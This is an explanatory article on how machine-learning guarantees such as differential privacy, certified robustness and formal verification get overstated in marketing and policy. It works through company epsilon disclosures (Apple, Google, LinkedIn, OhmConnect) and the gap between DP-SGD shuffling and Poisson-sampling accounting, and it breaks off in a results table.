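# The track record of "provably safe" claims in machine learning marketing and policy

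## What a mathematical guarantee says and how it can be overstated

A provable safety claim in machine learning is a claim that someone has mathematically proved that a system has a certain property. Most of what people know about such systems comes from testing, in which engineers run the system on many inputs and count the failures. Unlike testing, a proof can also establish what happens on inputs nobody tried, which is a large part of its appeal to buyers and regulators.

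Proofs of this sort come mainly from three fields. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the underlying data. Certified robustness proves that small, often invisible changes to an input cannot alter a model's answer. Formal verification proves that a system meets a written requirement. The theorems are mostly sound, but problems tend to start later, when someone describes a product built on a theorem to people who will never read the proof.

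### The form of a guarantee

A mathematical guarantee is a statement of the form "if conditions A hold, then system S has property P". Some guarantees also allow a stated probability of failure, such as one in a million. Leaving out the conditions turns the guarantee into a much stronger claim that nobody has proved.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, explain why so much hangs on the conditions. They study machines under software control, such as cars and drones. In their scheme the proof concerns a model of the machine, together with fixed material such as training data, and assumptions connect the model to the machine itself:

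(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

If an assumption fails in practice, the theorem still holds for the mathematical model but not for the real system. One example is a safety monitor calibrated on recorded driving data. Its error rate carries over to the road only while conditions there resemble those in the recordings, so a monitor calibrated on summer driving would have no guarantee in snow.

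Li and colleagues reviewed 104 academic papers from 2014 to 2024, chosen because they contained clear guarantees, and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. Authors rarely wrote the assumptions in a precise, testable form. They often left conditions on sensors and perception vague, and they seldom stated conditions on neural networks at all. A marketing department can hardly restate these conditions well if the original papers left them unclear.

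### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes, and the true number is 412. If it published that number, someone who already knew the status of every patient but one could work out the last patient's status by subtraction. So the hospital adds a random number, called noise, and publishes 409.

Differential privacy (DP), a definition that dates from 2006, makes this protection exact. It compares two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. Researchers call them neighbouring datasets. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

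Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ (delta) is zero, the inequality means that the hospital is about as likely to publish any given figure with a particular patient's data as without it. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. They differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the limit is roughly 22,000, which is almost no guarantee in the worst case. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised in March 2025, puts the consensus at ε ≤ 1 for strong protection in most cases. It also notes that many deployments have used values above 1, and that the practical effect of larger values depends heavily on the situation.

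The inequality also limits an attacker who wants to know whether a particular patient is in the database. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker's rate of correct hits can be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and false alarms held to 1%, no attack can correctly identify more than about 2.7% of the people in the data. A privacy auditor tests a claimed epsilon by running an attack many times. If the attack beats the limit by more than chance can explain, the claimed epsilon is false.

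Delta allows for rare events in which the epsilon bound gives no protection. The risk from a given delta depends on the size of the database. Near and Darais give the example of a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record, with no noise. This procedure satisfies the definition whenever delta is larger than 1/n. Even a delta of 0.00001 would permit it in a database of 200,000 patients.

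The amount of noise the hospital needs depends on the sensitivity of the figure, meaning the most that one person's data can change it. If each patient adds at most one to the count, the sensitivity is 1. The standard method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical peak with tails that fall off exponentially, and sets its width to sensitivity divided by ε. The guarantee holds because, with a true count c and noise of width b, the chance of publishing a figure near y is proportional to e^(−|y−c|/b). Moving c by 1 changes the exponent by at most 1/b, which equals ε. For ε = 0.5 the width is 2, and the published figure lands within 6 of the truth 95% of the time.

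The privacy unit and composition also matter a great deal in practice. The privacy unit is whatever changes between neighbouring datasets, such as a person, a person's data for one day, or a single hospital visit. Near and Darais consider it in many ways more important to real-world privacy than epsilon. If the unit is one visit, the guarantee hides any single visit, but an observer may still work out that somebody attends every week. Composition is the rule for repeated releases. In its simplest form, the epsilons add up, so ten analyses of the same data at 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 1.

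### Certificates and formal proofs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. A photograph of a stop sign with a few faint alterations, invisible to a driver, might come out as a speed limit. A certificate is a proved bound on how far an input can change before the model's answer can change. If the photograph has a certificate of size 0.5, then no alteration smaller than 0.5, on a stated measure of distance, will move the model off its answer. (Methods for computing such bounds differ, and some of them carry a small failure probability.)

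Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate describes how far an input can be altered without changing the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is right. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would have a certificate for all of them and still be useless. More worryingly, an input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, which then shows that the wrong answer is stable.

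Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) count a method as formal verification only if it yields something that a second, independent tool could check. They also warn: "Verification presupposes a specification." For example, if the specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

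A verifier, the tool that does the checking, is sound if whatever it declares proved is true. A tool that tested a program on a thousand lists and then printed "proved" would be unsound, because the program might fail on the next list. But even a sound verifier checks only the statement it is given. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an effort to put statistical learning theory into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The most dangerous failure in that work was a successful proof of a wrongly written statement. Three wrong statements had survived several rounds of AI review before a human found counterexamples. Some properties cannot yet be written as statements to prove. *AutoAssumption* (2026), on the automated discovery of algorithms for machine learning systems, notes that a proof can establish that one algorithm uses less memory than another, but only a benchmark can measure the quality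 of a language model's answers.

### From the theorem to the sales page

A theorem usually goes through several handovers before it reaches the public. A mathematician proves it, a programmer turns it into code, an organisation runs the code on its own data, and someone in communications writes the web page. The diabetes count can go wrong, or appear to, at each handover. Suppose the hospital starts from this guarantee: if each patient has at most one row in the table, the hospital releases the figure once, and the noise has the right width, then the release is differentially private with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, with the patient as the privacy unit.

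Later the hospital decides to publish counts for several hundred diagnoses at once. Its statisticians switch to Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve and distorts large batches of figures less but requires a δ above zero. They recalculate, and the web page now gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.0000001. This is a stated approximation, meaning that the guarantee is weaker and the hospital discloses this. That is not a fault, because the new guarantee is still a theorem and an outsider can compare δ with the number of patients to decide whether it is small enough. Requiring δ = 0 everywhere would also rule out useful work. For example, Near and Darais mention that letting the data determine which categories appear in a table is possible with a small δ but impossible under the stricter variants.

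Suppose instead that the hospital keeps the original method but connects the software to its appointments table, where a patient with twelve visits has twelve rows. The code works as intended, but this patient can now change the count by 12, so the real epsilon for that person is 6 and the factor in the inequality has gone from 1.6 to about 400. The web page still lists epsilon as 0.5. This is an unmet condition, because the hospital continues to claim the guarantee when the deployed system does not satisfy something the proof requires. Recomputing and publishing the count every week would be another case, since adding the weekly epsilons gives a total of 26 after a year.

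An implementation error is a fault in the code that breaks a guarantee that is correct on paper. Suppose the table covers a tenth of the region's patients, and a programmer multiplies the count by ten to estimate the regional total. One patient now shifts the result by 10, but the line that adds the noise still has the sensitivity set to 1, so the real epsilon is 5. Cebere and colleagues demonstrate their testing tool on nearly the same bug, with a multiplier of two. Subtler faults come from the way computers store numbers. Near and Darais describe how a small amount of noise can be lost to rounding when it is added to a very large number.

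Last, suppose every condition holds and the code is right, but the hospital tells patients on the web page that nobody can learn anything about them from the figures. This is an overextended description, which claims more than a true guarantee proves. If the counts show that nine in ten of the clinic's patients over 80 have diabetes, an acquaintance of an 85-year-old patient can make a good guess. Differential privacy still holds, because the guess would be just as good if the hospital had deleted that patient's record beforehand, but the acquaintance has learned something about the patient. Differential privacy also doesn't protect against a thief who copies the raw table. When NIST announced the final guidelines, it used a similar example to show why they were needed. A software vendor might guarantee that its product makes it "impossible to re-identify" anyone in a database.

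Whether a failure counts as an unmet condition or an implementation error can depend on the documentation. The hospital broke a condition if the software's manual required one row per patient, but the code is at fault if its makers advertised protection for patients whatever the table looked like. Cebere and colleagues found that this kind of ambiguity repeatedly causes bugs in DP software. For example, some definitions form a neighbouring dataset by adding or removing a person, while others replace one person with another. Code that treats the number of records as public is safe under replacement but can leak that number under addition and removal.

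### When the label stays on

The test for any of these cases is whether the public description kept "provable", "guaranteed", "certified" or "differentially private" when a condition of the proof had failed or had not been mentioned.

The hospital that publishes its δ passes the test. The hospital with twelve rows for one patient fails as long as its page reads "differentially private, ε = 0.5 per patient". It could pass by changing "per patient" to "per visit", although this would not make the patient with twelve visits any safer. The test checks whether the label is accurate, so a weak guarantee can pass. It ignores intent, which matters for assigning blame but much less to the person whose record leaks. A vendor that makes a false claim in good faith because of an undiscovered bug therefore still fails.

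Pages commonly call a system "differentially private" without giving epsilon or the privacy unit, so a reader cannot tell ε = 0.5 from ε = 50. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 12 differential privacy experts for *We Need a Standard*, write that real deployments often do not fully disclose their guarantees, and that the omissions can mislead people about how strong the guarantees are. Overextended descriptions are a separate problem, because the label is accurate but the words around it claim too much.

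### Why nobody can give a simple failure rate

The failure rate of "provably safe" claims can't be calculated because no complete list of them exists. Differential privacy comes closest to having one. In 2019, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" where organisations would record the choices they made in using it. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, still found the information scattered over papers, blog posts and talks. They cite a survey that found at least 42 reported deployments, and their own prototype registry described 21. By December 2025 a public version had over 30 entries, according to *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that NIST host it.

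Even a full registry would hold only what organisations choose to make public. Harvard's engineering school says the companies and agencies in the database "self-reported" their deployments. The 16 practitioners in the study by Nanayakkara and colleagues said that the effort and the risk of exposing their choices were obstacles to joining. A company with an embarrassingly high epsilon has the least reason to report it. The registry also covers only differential privacy.

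Audits have a different bias, since auditors pick their targets. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source DP libraries and reported 13 violations. These figures do not show that every DP library is broken, and dividing one by the other does not give a meaningful failure rate. The researchers chose the libraries, left out those that run on distributed systems, and stopped at the first bug in each implementation they tested, so the true number of faults could be higher. They found no violations in several libraries, but an audit covers only the datasets and program paths that the auditor tries, so passing one does not prove the code correct.

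Publication probably skews the research record further towards failure, because researchers can publish a broken guarantee, while an unsuccessful attack may never be reported. Cebere and colleagues do report their clean results, but they give the libraries with bugs separate subsections and cover five clean ones in a single paragraph. Company announcements are skewed towards success, since a vendor that finds its own guarantee broken can often fix it without telling anyone. These biases will not cancel exactly, and the size of each is unknown. A count of failures therefore means little without the number of systems examined and an account of who chose them.

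## What companies disclosed about differential privacy

Some companies that advertise differential privacy have published neither epsilon nor the privacy unit. Apple published both only after researchers had reverse-engineered its software, and several other companies' figures correspond to much weaker privacy guarantees than they seem to. Working out what an attacker could learn at a given epsilon helps in interpreting any of these figures.

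### What epsilon means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker suspects that a particular patient is in the hospital's diabetes table, and then sees the published count. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds of the suspicion by a ratio: how likely that count would be if the patient were in the table, divided by how likely it would be if not. When δ is zero, differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε. So

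posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds

where the prior odds are the attacker's odds before seeing the count and the posterior odds are those afterwards.

A 1% suspicion means odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, those odds can rise to at most 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%, so the attacker has learned very little. At ε = 8, the odds can grow by a factor of about 2,980, raising the suspicion to as much as 97%. At ε = 16, the factor is almost nine million, and the guarantee no longer rules out near certainty. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines calculates in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that an attacker who starts at 10% can end up more than 99% sure at ε = 7. All of these figures are upper limits, and a real attacker may fall far short of them.

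The ceiling also applies to only one privacy unit. If a phone keyboard has ε = 16 per user per day, that limit covers only what the phone sends in one day. For anyone who can link 30 days of reports from the same phone, the epsilons add up to 480.

Smaller figures can be just as hard to compare. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Desfontaines imagines one system with ε = 0.2 per user per day and another with ε = 3 per user per month. The first protects any single day better, but its ε adds up to 6 over 30 days, so the second is better over the month. Even the word "user" can mean a device, an account or a household.

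### Apple

At its developers' conference in June 2016, Apple made differential privacy a headline feature of iOS 10. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, said the work on iOS 10 "would be meaningless if it came at the expense of your privacy", Fortune (2016) reported. Apple said in a written statement, quoted by Digital Trends, that the technique would help it discover usage patterns "without compromising individual privacy".

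Aaron Roth, co-author of a textbook on differential privacy, called Apple's move "visionary". A Google researcher relayed the praise in Windows on Theory's *Differential Privacy in Your Pocket* (2016) but hoped Apple would explain the technology, since Google had released its own code for Chrome. Security expert Bruce Schneier was more cautious, writing that week that "we know very little about the details", according to eWeek's *Apple to Use Differential Privacy to Get User Insights Without IDs*.

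Apple chose local differential privacy, in which each phone adds noise to its data before sending it, whereas in the central kind someone holds the true data and adds noise to the results. Apple later described its method in *Learning with Privacy at Scale*. When a user types an emoji, the phone turns it into a row of 1,024 bits with a single 1, then flips each bit with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is about 12% at ε = 4. Before flipping, the rows for any two emoji differ in at most two bits. Each of those bits changes the probability of a given output by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so together they change it by at most e^ε, the limit that differential privacy sets. Apple typically receives a row with more than a hundred wrong bits, which reveals little about any one person. When it adds up rows from millions of phones, the errors largely cancel.

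That article came out in December 2017, a year and a half after the keynote, when MacRumors covered it in *Here's How Apple Improves the iOS and Mac User Experience* (2017). By then outsiders had already worked out many of the numbers. Tang, Korolova and colleagues had decompiled the Mac version of the software, traced it as it ran, and edited its settings to see what changed. They reported their findings that September in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017).

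Each record that left the computer had an epsilon of 1 or 2, and Apple's code set the maximum at 2. The system topped up each user's allowance every day. It permitted two new words a day at ε = 2 each, plus ten app links, one search hint and one emoji at ε = 1 each, for a daily total of 16. The app links did not seem to work on the Mac, so the daily total there was 6 in practice. On iOS 10, which allowed fewer new words, it was 14. Unused allowance carried over, and there was no cap on the total over the life of a device.

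Tang and colleagues also examined a test version of iOS 11 and found that the daily epsilon had risen by at least 29. Apple had not disclosed any of these values, so it could change them without anyone noticing. The researchers credited Apple with several safeguards against tampering. They could confirm which epsilon the software used for emoji and new words, but they had no good way to check the privacy algorithms in full because the code was compiled.

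Apple disputed much of this. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*, the company said the researchers had simply added up the epsilons for different kinds of data, assuming that somebody could piece the records together. Apple also said that it rejects IP addresses, limits how long it stores the data and collects it only from users who opt in.

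The reply has some merit. Adding epsilons gives the right worst case for an attacker who can tell which records came from the same person, and Apple says its server discards that information. Tang and colleagues listed the effect of discarding it as a question for future work. However, the appeal of the local method was that users would not have to trust Apple's server. The reply also doesn't address how privacy loss grows within a single category, where one emoji record a day at ε = 1 adds up to ε = 365 over a year.

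A later Google system, which finds new words for the Gboard keyboard, uses ε = 10 for anyone who sees what a phone sends. For someone who sees only the combined results, Desfontaines gives ε = 0.32, with a tiny δ. Both figures are correct, but they describe different attackers, so a company that publishes only the smaller one should say whom it expects users to trust.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ran a commentary in which a researcher defended Apple more bluntly. The researcher argued that epsilons of 6 and 14 "tell us nothing", because epsilon is a worst-case bound and the data might be far safer than that bound suggests. The researcher's group had collected statistics from over 13,000 users at ε = 1, and believed it could have collected far more without coming close to identifying anybody. The researcher blamed academics for overselling differential privacy.

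At a bound of 14, the theorem rules out very little, though that isn't evidence of a leak. Whatever protection users have must come mostly from Apple's other precautions, which nobody has proved anything about. The digital rights group Access Now came to a similar view in *Differential privacy, part 3*. It thought the system gave strong protection in practice, but that this did not excuse a company that advertised differential privacy while allowing unlimited privacy loss over time.

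Access Now compared Apple with Google, which had put differential privacy into Chrome in 2014 with far less publicity. Google published a paper before deployment and made the code public, so anyone could see that 107 of Chrome's 135 private metrics had a permanent privacy budget of 4.39 and the other 28 had 7.78. This openness also let Access Now find flaws. For example, Chrome on Android reported a website when it showed an app banner and again when the user dismissed it. Chrome counted the two reports against separate budgets, although both revealed the same visit.

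Apple eventually published its parameters. Its overview was public by early November 2017, when The Loop's *Differential Privacy paper from Apple* (2017) linked to it. A copy of Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* archived in 2022 gives ε = 4 for each emoji, typed word, search hint and Safari record, and ε = 2 for health data types. Phones may send one or two records a day for each feature. Adding these up by Tang and colleagues' method gives a total ε of 38 per user per day, well above the 14 they had found in iOS 10. Apple thus disclosed more without strengthening the formal guarantee. Researchers at Imperial College London have shown that an attacker could infer a user's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings from data collected under Apple's scheme, according to Brogan's *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed*.

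Apple's fault was that it used the term "differential privacy" for over a year while withholding epsilon and the unit it applied to, and that it placed the term next to a promise about "individual privacy" that a per-record guarantee can't support. No one has shown that the per-record guarantee itself was false, though people sometimes remember the case as a broken promise. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, writes that Apple had advertised an epsilon of 1, but Tang and colleagues found no published value, and the 1 came from settings files on the computer.

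### Published numbers that mislead

Even a published epsilon can give readers the wrong idea. LinkedIn lets marketers ask questions about the users who engage with their content. According to Desfontaines's list, each answer has ε = 0.15 with the LinkedIn user as the privacy unit, so one answer could raise a 1% suspicion about a user to at most 1.2%. But marketers can ask many questions, and LinkedIn's cap allows each analyst a monthly total of ε = 34.9, at which the odds could be multiplied by more than a thousand trillion. The allowance resets every month, and each analyst has a separate one. LinkedIn does take further precautions, such as returning the same noise when an analyst repeats a question on the same day, so that the analyst cannot average it away. LinkedIn was open about both figures, but 0.15 on its own would be badly misleading.

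Google shared data on movement within cities with researchers, and the resulting paper gave ε = 0.66 and a negligible delta but did not spell out the privacy unit. The guarantee covered whether a given user had travelled from one particular area to another, each about 1.3 square kilometres, during one week, but readers could easily have taken the unit to be a person. A person who made ten different trips that week would have a total epsilon of about 6.6. Someone with a 1% suspicion about that person could then become up to 88% certain, compared with 1.9% at the published epsilon. After other researchers pointed out the problem, the team that wrote the paper published a clarification.

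OhmConnect, an energy company, is a case where the published epsilon itself was wrong. A firm called Recurve helped it share data from customers' smart meters. The project used only a random sample of the data, 12.4% of it. Sampling strengthens privacy, because an attacker can't be sure that a given customer is in the sample at all. The technical paper started from ε = 6.8 and multiplied by 0.124 to get 0.843. That shortcut is roughly right for very small epsilons, but at 6.8 it fails badly. Desfontaines recalculated with the correct formula:

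ε = ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)) ≈ 4.72

A 1% suspicion could therefore have risen to at most about 53%, whereas readers of the paper would have calculated a maximum of 2.3%. The ceiling could be higher still, because the formula assumes uniformly random sampling and the paper also mentions stratified sampling, which draws separately from different groups. If the formula does not cover stratified sampling, the result goes back to 6.8 and the ceiling to 90%. That possible sampling problem would be an unmet condition. The multiplication error is unlike any mistake in the hospital example, because the software may have worked exactly as intended while the guarantee was miscalculated.

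The US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns, a set of statistics about firms, has one of the larger epsilons in the list. The Bureau has published demonstration tables in which the protection varies with a firm's size. Desfontaines calculates ε = 34.92 for a business with four employees and an annual payroll of $100,000. Payrolls are hard to protect because a few firms are enormous, and noise large enough to hide them would overwhelm the figures for the rest. Any single epsilon for the whole release would therefore be misleading.

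Some organisations also leave steps out of the privacy calculation. Facebook published maps of how much people moved around during the pandemic, with a total of ε = 2 per user per day. It omitted regions with fewer than 300 users, apparently without adding noise to the count used for that decision. An attacker who knew of 299 users in a region could therefore learn from its appearance on the map that there was at least one more, which is the kind of inference by subtraction that differential privacy is meant to prevent. LinkedIn's report on sought-after skills also includes a preliminary step without differential privacy, and Desfontaines concludes that no exact guarantee is possible for it. Both companies seem not to have met the conditions for the guarantee, though Facebook's 300-user threshold probably reveals very little about anyone.

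### The dispute over large epsilons

Large epsilons are common, and experts disagree about how concerning they are. One argument for tolerating them is that a calculated epsilon often overstates the privacy loss. Desfontaines imagines a hospital that trains a model to predict the length of patients' stays and calculates ε = 42. A more careful calculation might show that the same program satisfies ε = 21. The program would leak as much as before, but the hospital could prove a stronger guarantee. The hospital might also find that the program satisfies ε = 7 for each visit and ε = 2 for each diagnosis, and that most patients came only once.

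Large epsilon values also seem to protect data surprisingly well against practical attacks. Desfontaines says this of both machine learning models and published statistics, but warns that the evidence is limited and that researchers do not fully understand the effect. The usual alternative is to anonymise the data with informal methods, which attackers keep breaking. John Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Census Bureau, told Desfontaines that the traditional methods have "an infinite privacy loss", so any finite value is a start.

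Cyffers also argues that how much privacy a given ε provides depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose a phone reports which of 3,790 emoji its owner used. With some probability it gives the true answer, and otherwise it picks one of the others at random. At ε = 1.1, the answer would be wrong 99.92% of the time. At an ε of about 9.3, which sounds like no privacy at all, it would still be wrong 25% of the time.

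The odds formula explains why. An attacker with no idea which emoji it was starts at a probability of 1 in 3,790, and multiplying the odds by 11,000 raises that only to 75%. But if the attacker already had a 10% suspicion, the same report could raise it to 99.9%. The argument therefore works for an attacker who starts with no information, but much less well for a jealous partner or an employer who already suspects something.

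Cyffers worries most about the effects of an obsession with epsilon. Managers who hear that nobody knows how to choose epsilon may give up on differential privacy and buy something with no proof behind it. Researchers may make epsilon smaller by protecting less. "Label" differential privacy, for example, treats only the outcome that a model predicts as private. The developers of a disease model could then report a small epsilon that doesn't cover patients' medical histories.

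These are good reasons to use differential privacy even when epsilon has to be large, but they are a weaker defence of the marketing. If a system with ε = 14 resists every known attack, those are encouraging test results, but a proof was supposed to offer more than test results. Cyffers seems to accept this, and suggests that organisations that have to use a high epsilon can still use the method "without claiming full privacy guarantees".

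### How much is public

Desfontaines's list has 26 entries with both a documented epsilon and a privacy unit, including the 2020 US census and counting Apple's features as one entry. He names another 15 projects separately because their public documents lack one or both, or give no formal guarantee. The 26 entries are 63% of the 41 total, but the disclosure rate for the industry is probably lower, because he left out organisations that claim to use differential privacy without pointing to a specific project. He also collected the cases himself and says the list is almost certainly incomplete.

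The 15 fall short in different ways. Microsoft gives no parameters for Workplace Analytics, which shows managers how their teams use workplace tools, and Google gives none for two features of Google Maps. Apple published ε = 1 for a feature that learns which places people often photograph, but not the privacy unit. Spectus, a location data company, published ε = 10 for its figures on movement during Hurricane Irma, but also omitted the privacy unit.

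For a Google system that improves text selection on Android, Desfontaines reports an epsilon "in the hundreds" and no unit. At ε = 100, the multiplier on the attacker's odds has 44 digits. The system may still be reasonably private, because its design also relies on the server following the rules, but the epsilon is not evidence of that. The list also gives an epsilon "in the hundreds" for LinkedIn's statistics on individual posts.

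*Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) compares deployed systems with academic research. Of the 140 sources it reviews, 42 describe deployments (32 commercial, 10 by governments or non-profits) and 81 are academic studies. The median epsilon was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 for academic work. The paper also mentions Uber, which built a system for private queries on customers' location data and is in neither part of Desfontaines's list.

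The medians are hard to compare directly because Khavkin and Toch converted figures for continuing data collection to a daily value where they could, but left figures for one-off releases unchanged. A company's 2.7 may therefore apply to each day, while a government office's 5.8 may apply to a single release, so the higher government figure does not necessarily mean weaker protection. For the same reason, the gap between companies and academics is probably larger than the medians suggest.

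Apple has defended its epsilon values as consistent with proposals from researchers, a claim that is more reasonable than the median of 0.1 suggests. Most academic studies use the central method, while the local method needs a larger epsilon to produce useful results because every phone adds its own noise.

Epsilon can also rise between testing and deployment. Microsoft researchers tested a system for suggesting email replies mainly at ε = 3, and the company deployed it at ε = 4, the limit under its own policy. Khavkin and Toch call this a 33% weakening, but the factor by which an attacker's odds can increase rose from 20 to 55. Google's figures for Google Trends, ε = 6 in experiments and ε = 2 in the product, are not directly comparable, because the first covers a user and the second covers a single query by a user. Somebody who searches for four different things reaches a total of 8.

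Companies gave no reason for their choice of epsilon in 8 of 32 commercial deployments. Academics gave none in 48 of 81 papers, though people's privacy doesn't usually depend on an academic experiment.

The public registry of deployments is supposed to bring order to all this, but collecting the entries is only half the work, because two careful readers can give different epsilons for the same system:

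| Deployment | Desfontaines | Khavkin and Toch | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, new typed words | 16 | 8 | A full day, or one of two daily records |
| LinkedIn, companies hiring most | 14.4 | 4.8 | Each hiring event appears in three monthly reports, or one report alone |
| OhmConnect | 4.72 | 6.8 | With or without the effect of sampling |
| Wikipedia page views since 2023 | 0.72 | 0.998 | Different choices of delta |
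| County Business Patterns, example firm | 34.92 | 35.62 | Different formulas for converting from another privacy measure |

Apple's row is even more confusing because the archived copy of its overview gives an epsilon of 4 per record, while both surveys imply 8. The discrepancies in the last two rows hardly matter in practice, but the figures in the first two differ by factors of two and three. Because epsilon appears in an exponent, these differences change the attacker's possible gain by factors in the thousands. To allow comparisons between companies, a registry entry would need to state the privacy unit, the delta and the number of releases next to every epsilon.

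## When the software does not match the privacy proof

The odds calculations for companies such as LinkedIn assume that the running software has the epsilon its makers publish. For machine learning models this is a bold assumption, because the proof covers a training procedure with thousands of steps and the code has to follow every one. Researchers who compared code with proofs have found bugs, some elementary. Apart from bugs, they have found that many developers train their models one way and calculate epsilon as if they had trained them another way.

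### How private training works

The standard way to train a model with a privacy guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. In ordinary training, the software takes a small batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, a long list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model so that it does better on that example. It averages the gradients, adjusts the model and moves on to the next batch. An unusual example, such as the record of a patient with a rare disease, can leave a visible trace in the finished model. DP-SGD limits that trace as follows:

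1. Draw a random batch from the training records.
2. Clip each record's gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise to every number in the total, and use the result to adjust the model. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the "noise multiplier".
4. Calculate the epsilon and delta of the whole run from σ, the number of batches and the way the software drew them. Developers call this accounting.

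Clipping does the job that sensitivity did in the diabetes count. A gradient g becomes

g × min(1, C / length of g)

so with C = 1 a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is. No record can move the total by more than C, and noise in proportion to C can therefore hide it.

Noise also makes the model less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best private classifier got about 60% right at an epsilon of about 1, and developers needed an epsilon of about 8 to get above 80%. Classifiers trained without privacy exceed 99%. So developers want the smallest epsilon they can justify for a given amount of noise, and the random draw in step 1 helps them a great deal. If a record has only a 1% chance of being in a batch,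 an attacker who studies the update from that batch can't tell whether the record was in it.

### Poisson sampling and shuffling

The standard accounting assumes Poisson sampling, in which the training software decides independently, for each batch, whether to include each record. With 10,000 records and an average batch of 100, each record has a 1% chance of being in any given batch. One batch may contain 93 records and the next 108. Over 100 batches, some records appear three times and others never. Because the decisions are independent, the accounting software can analyse each batch separately and then combine the results.

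Most training code shuffles the records instead. It puts them in random order and splits them into 100 batches of exactly 100, so each record appears once in every pass through the data. This is faster because picking records at random is slow when the dataset doesn't fit in memory, and because much training hardware and software works best with batches of a fixed size. Google's AI chips require fixed-size batches. Developers who shuffle often still report the epsilon for Poisson sampling.

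This mismatch has existed since the method was introduced. Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled the training examples "for efficiency" but assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis". In a 2023 survey, Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues called the practice "common, though inaccurate". The privacy proof requires independent draws, so code that shuffles instead doesn't meet its conditions.

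*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much the choice between shuffling and Poisson sampling can affect privacy. It considers a dataset in which every record is −1 except one, which is either +1 or blank, and an attacker trying to find out which. The software releases each batch's total with noise added. With shuffled batches of 100, every total is −100 before the noise, except in the batch with the odd record, where it is −98 or −99. The other records therefore help the attacker find that batch. With Poisson sampling they don't, because each record is assigned to batches independently of the others.

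For one pass of 10,000 batches, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96. Shuffling gives more than 10.99, barely better than never shuffling (about 11). Ignoring δ, an attacker's odds could grow by a factor of nearly 60,000, whereas the reported Poisson figure implies a factor of about 7. At σ = 1.3 the gap is still more than eightfold, but both values of ε are small (0.031 for Poisson sampling and at least 0.26 for shuffling), so the difference would matter much less to anyone in the data.

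At very large epsilons, shuffling gives stronger privacy than Poisson sampling, so whether the Poisson figure overstates a model's privacy depends on its settings. Developers who shuffle can honestly report the epsilon for processing the records in a fixed order instead, because Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling never gives weaker privacy than a fixed order. That epsilon is easy to calculate but much less attractive, at 11 instead of 1.96 in this example.

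### Measuring the gap

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, tested the same mismatch with a privacy audit. They ran the training many times, each time with either a chosen target record or a blank in its place, and an attacker guessed from the output which it was. Rearranging the limit that differential privacy puts on correct hits turns the rates of false alarms (α) and misses (β) into a minimum for the true epsilon:

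ε ≥ ln((1 − β − δ) / α)

The formula also holds with α and β swapped, and the auditor uses the larger result. If an attacker misses the target half the time but raises a false alarm only 1% of the time, ε must be at least about 3.9, which would disprove a claim of ε = 1. To allow for chance, Annamalai and colleagues use the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals instead of the observed rates.

They took 101 combinations of settings from two prominent papers on private training, one about image classifiers and one about language models. The image paper says openly that its authors shuffled and reported Poisson figures. The language paper doesn't mention shuffling, but its code uses a standard data loader that shuffles. To make the audit affordable, the researchers replaced the model with a stripped-down procedure that only adds up numbers and noise, and they let the attacker control every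 number. In two-thirds of the settings the measured epsilon was substantially higher than the claimed one. The largest gap for each dataset was:

| Dataset | Claimed ε | Measured ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 6.24 | 6.39 | 1.02 |
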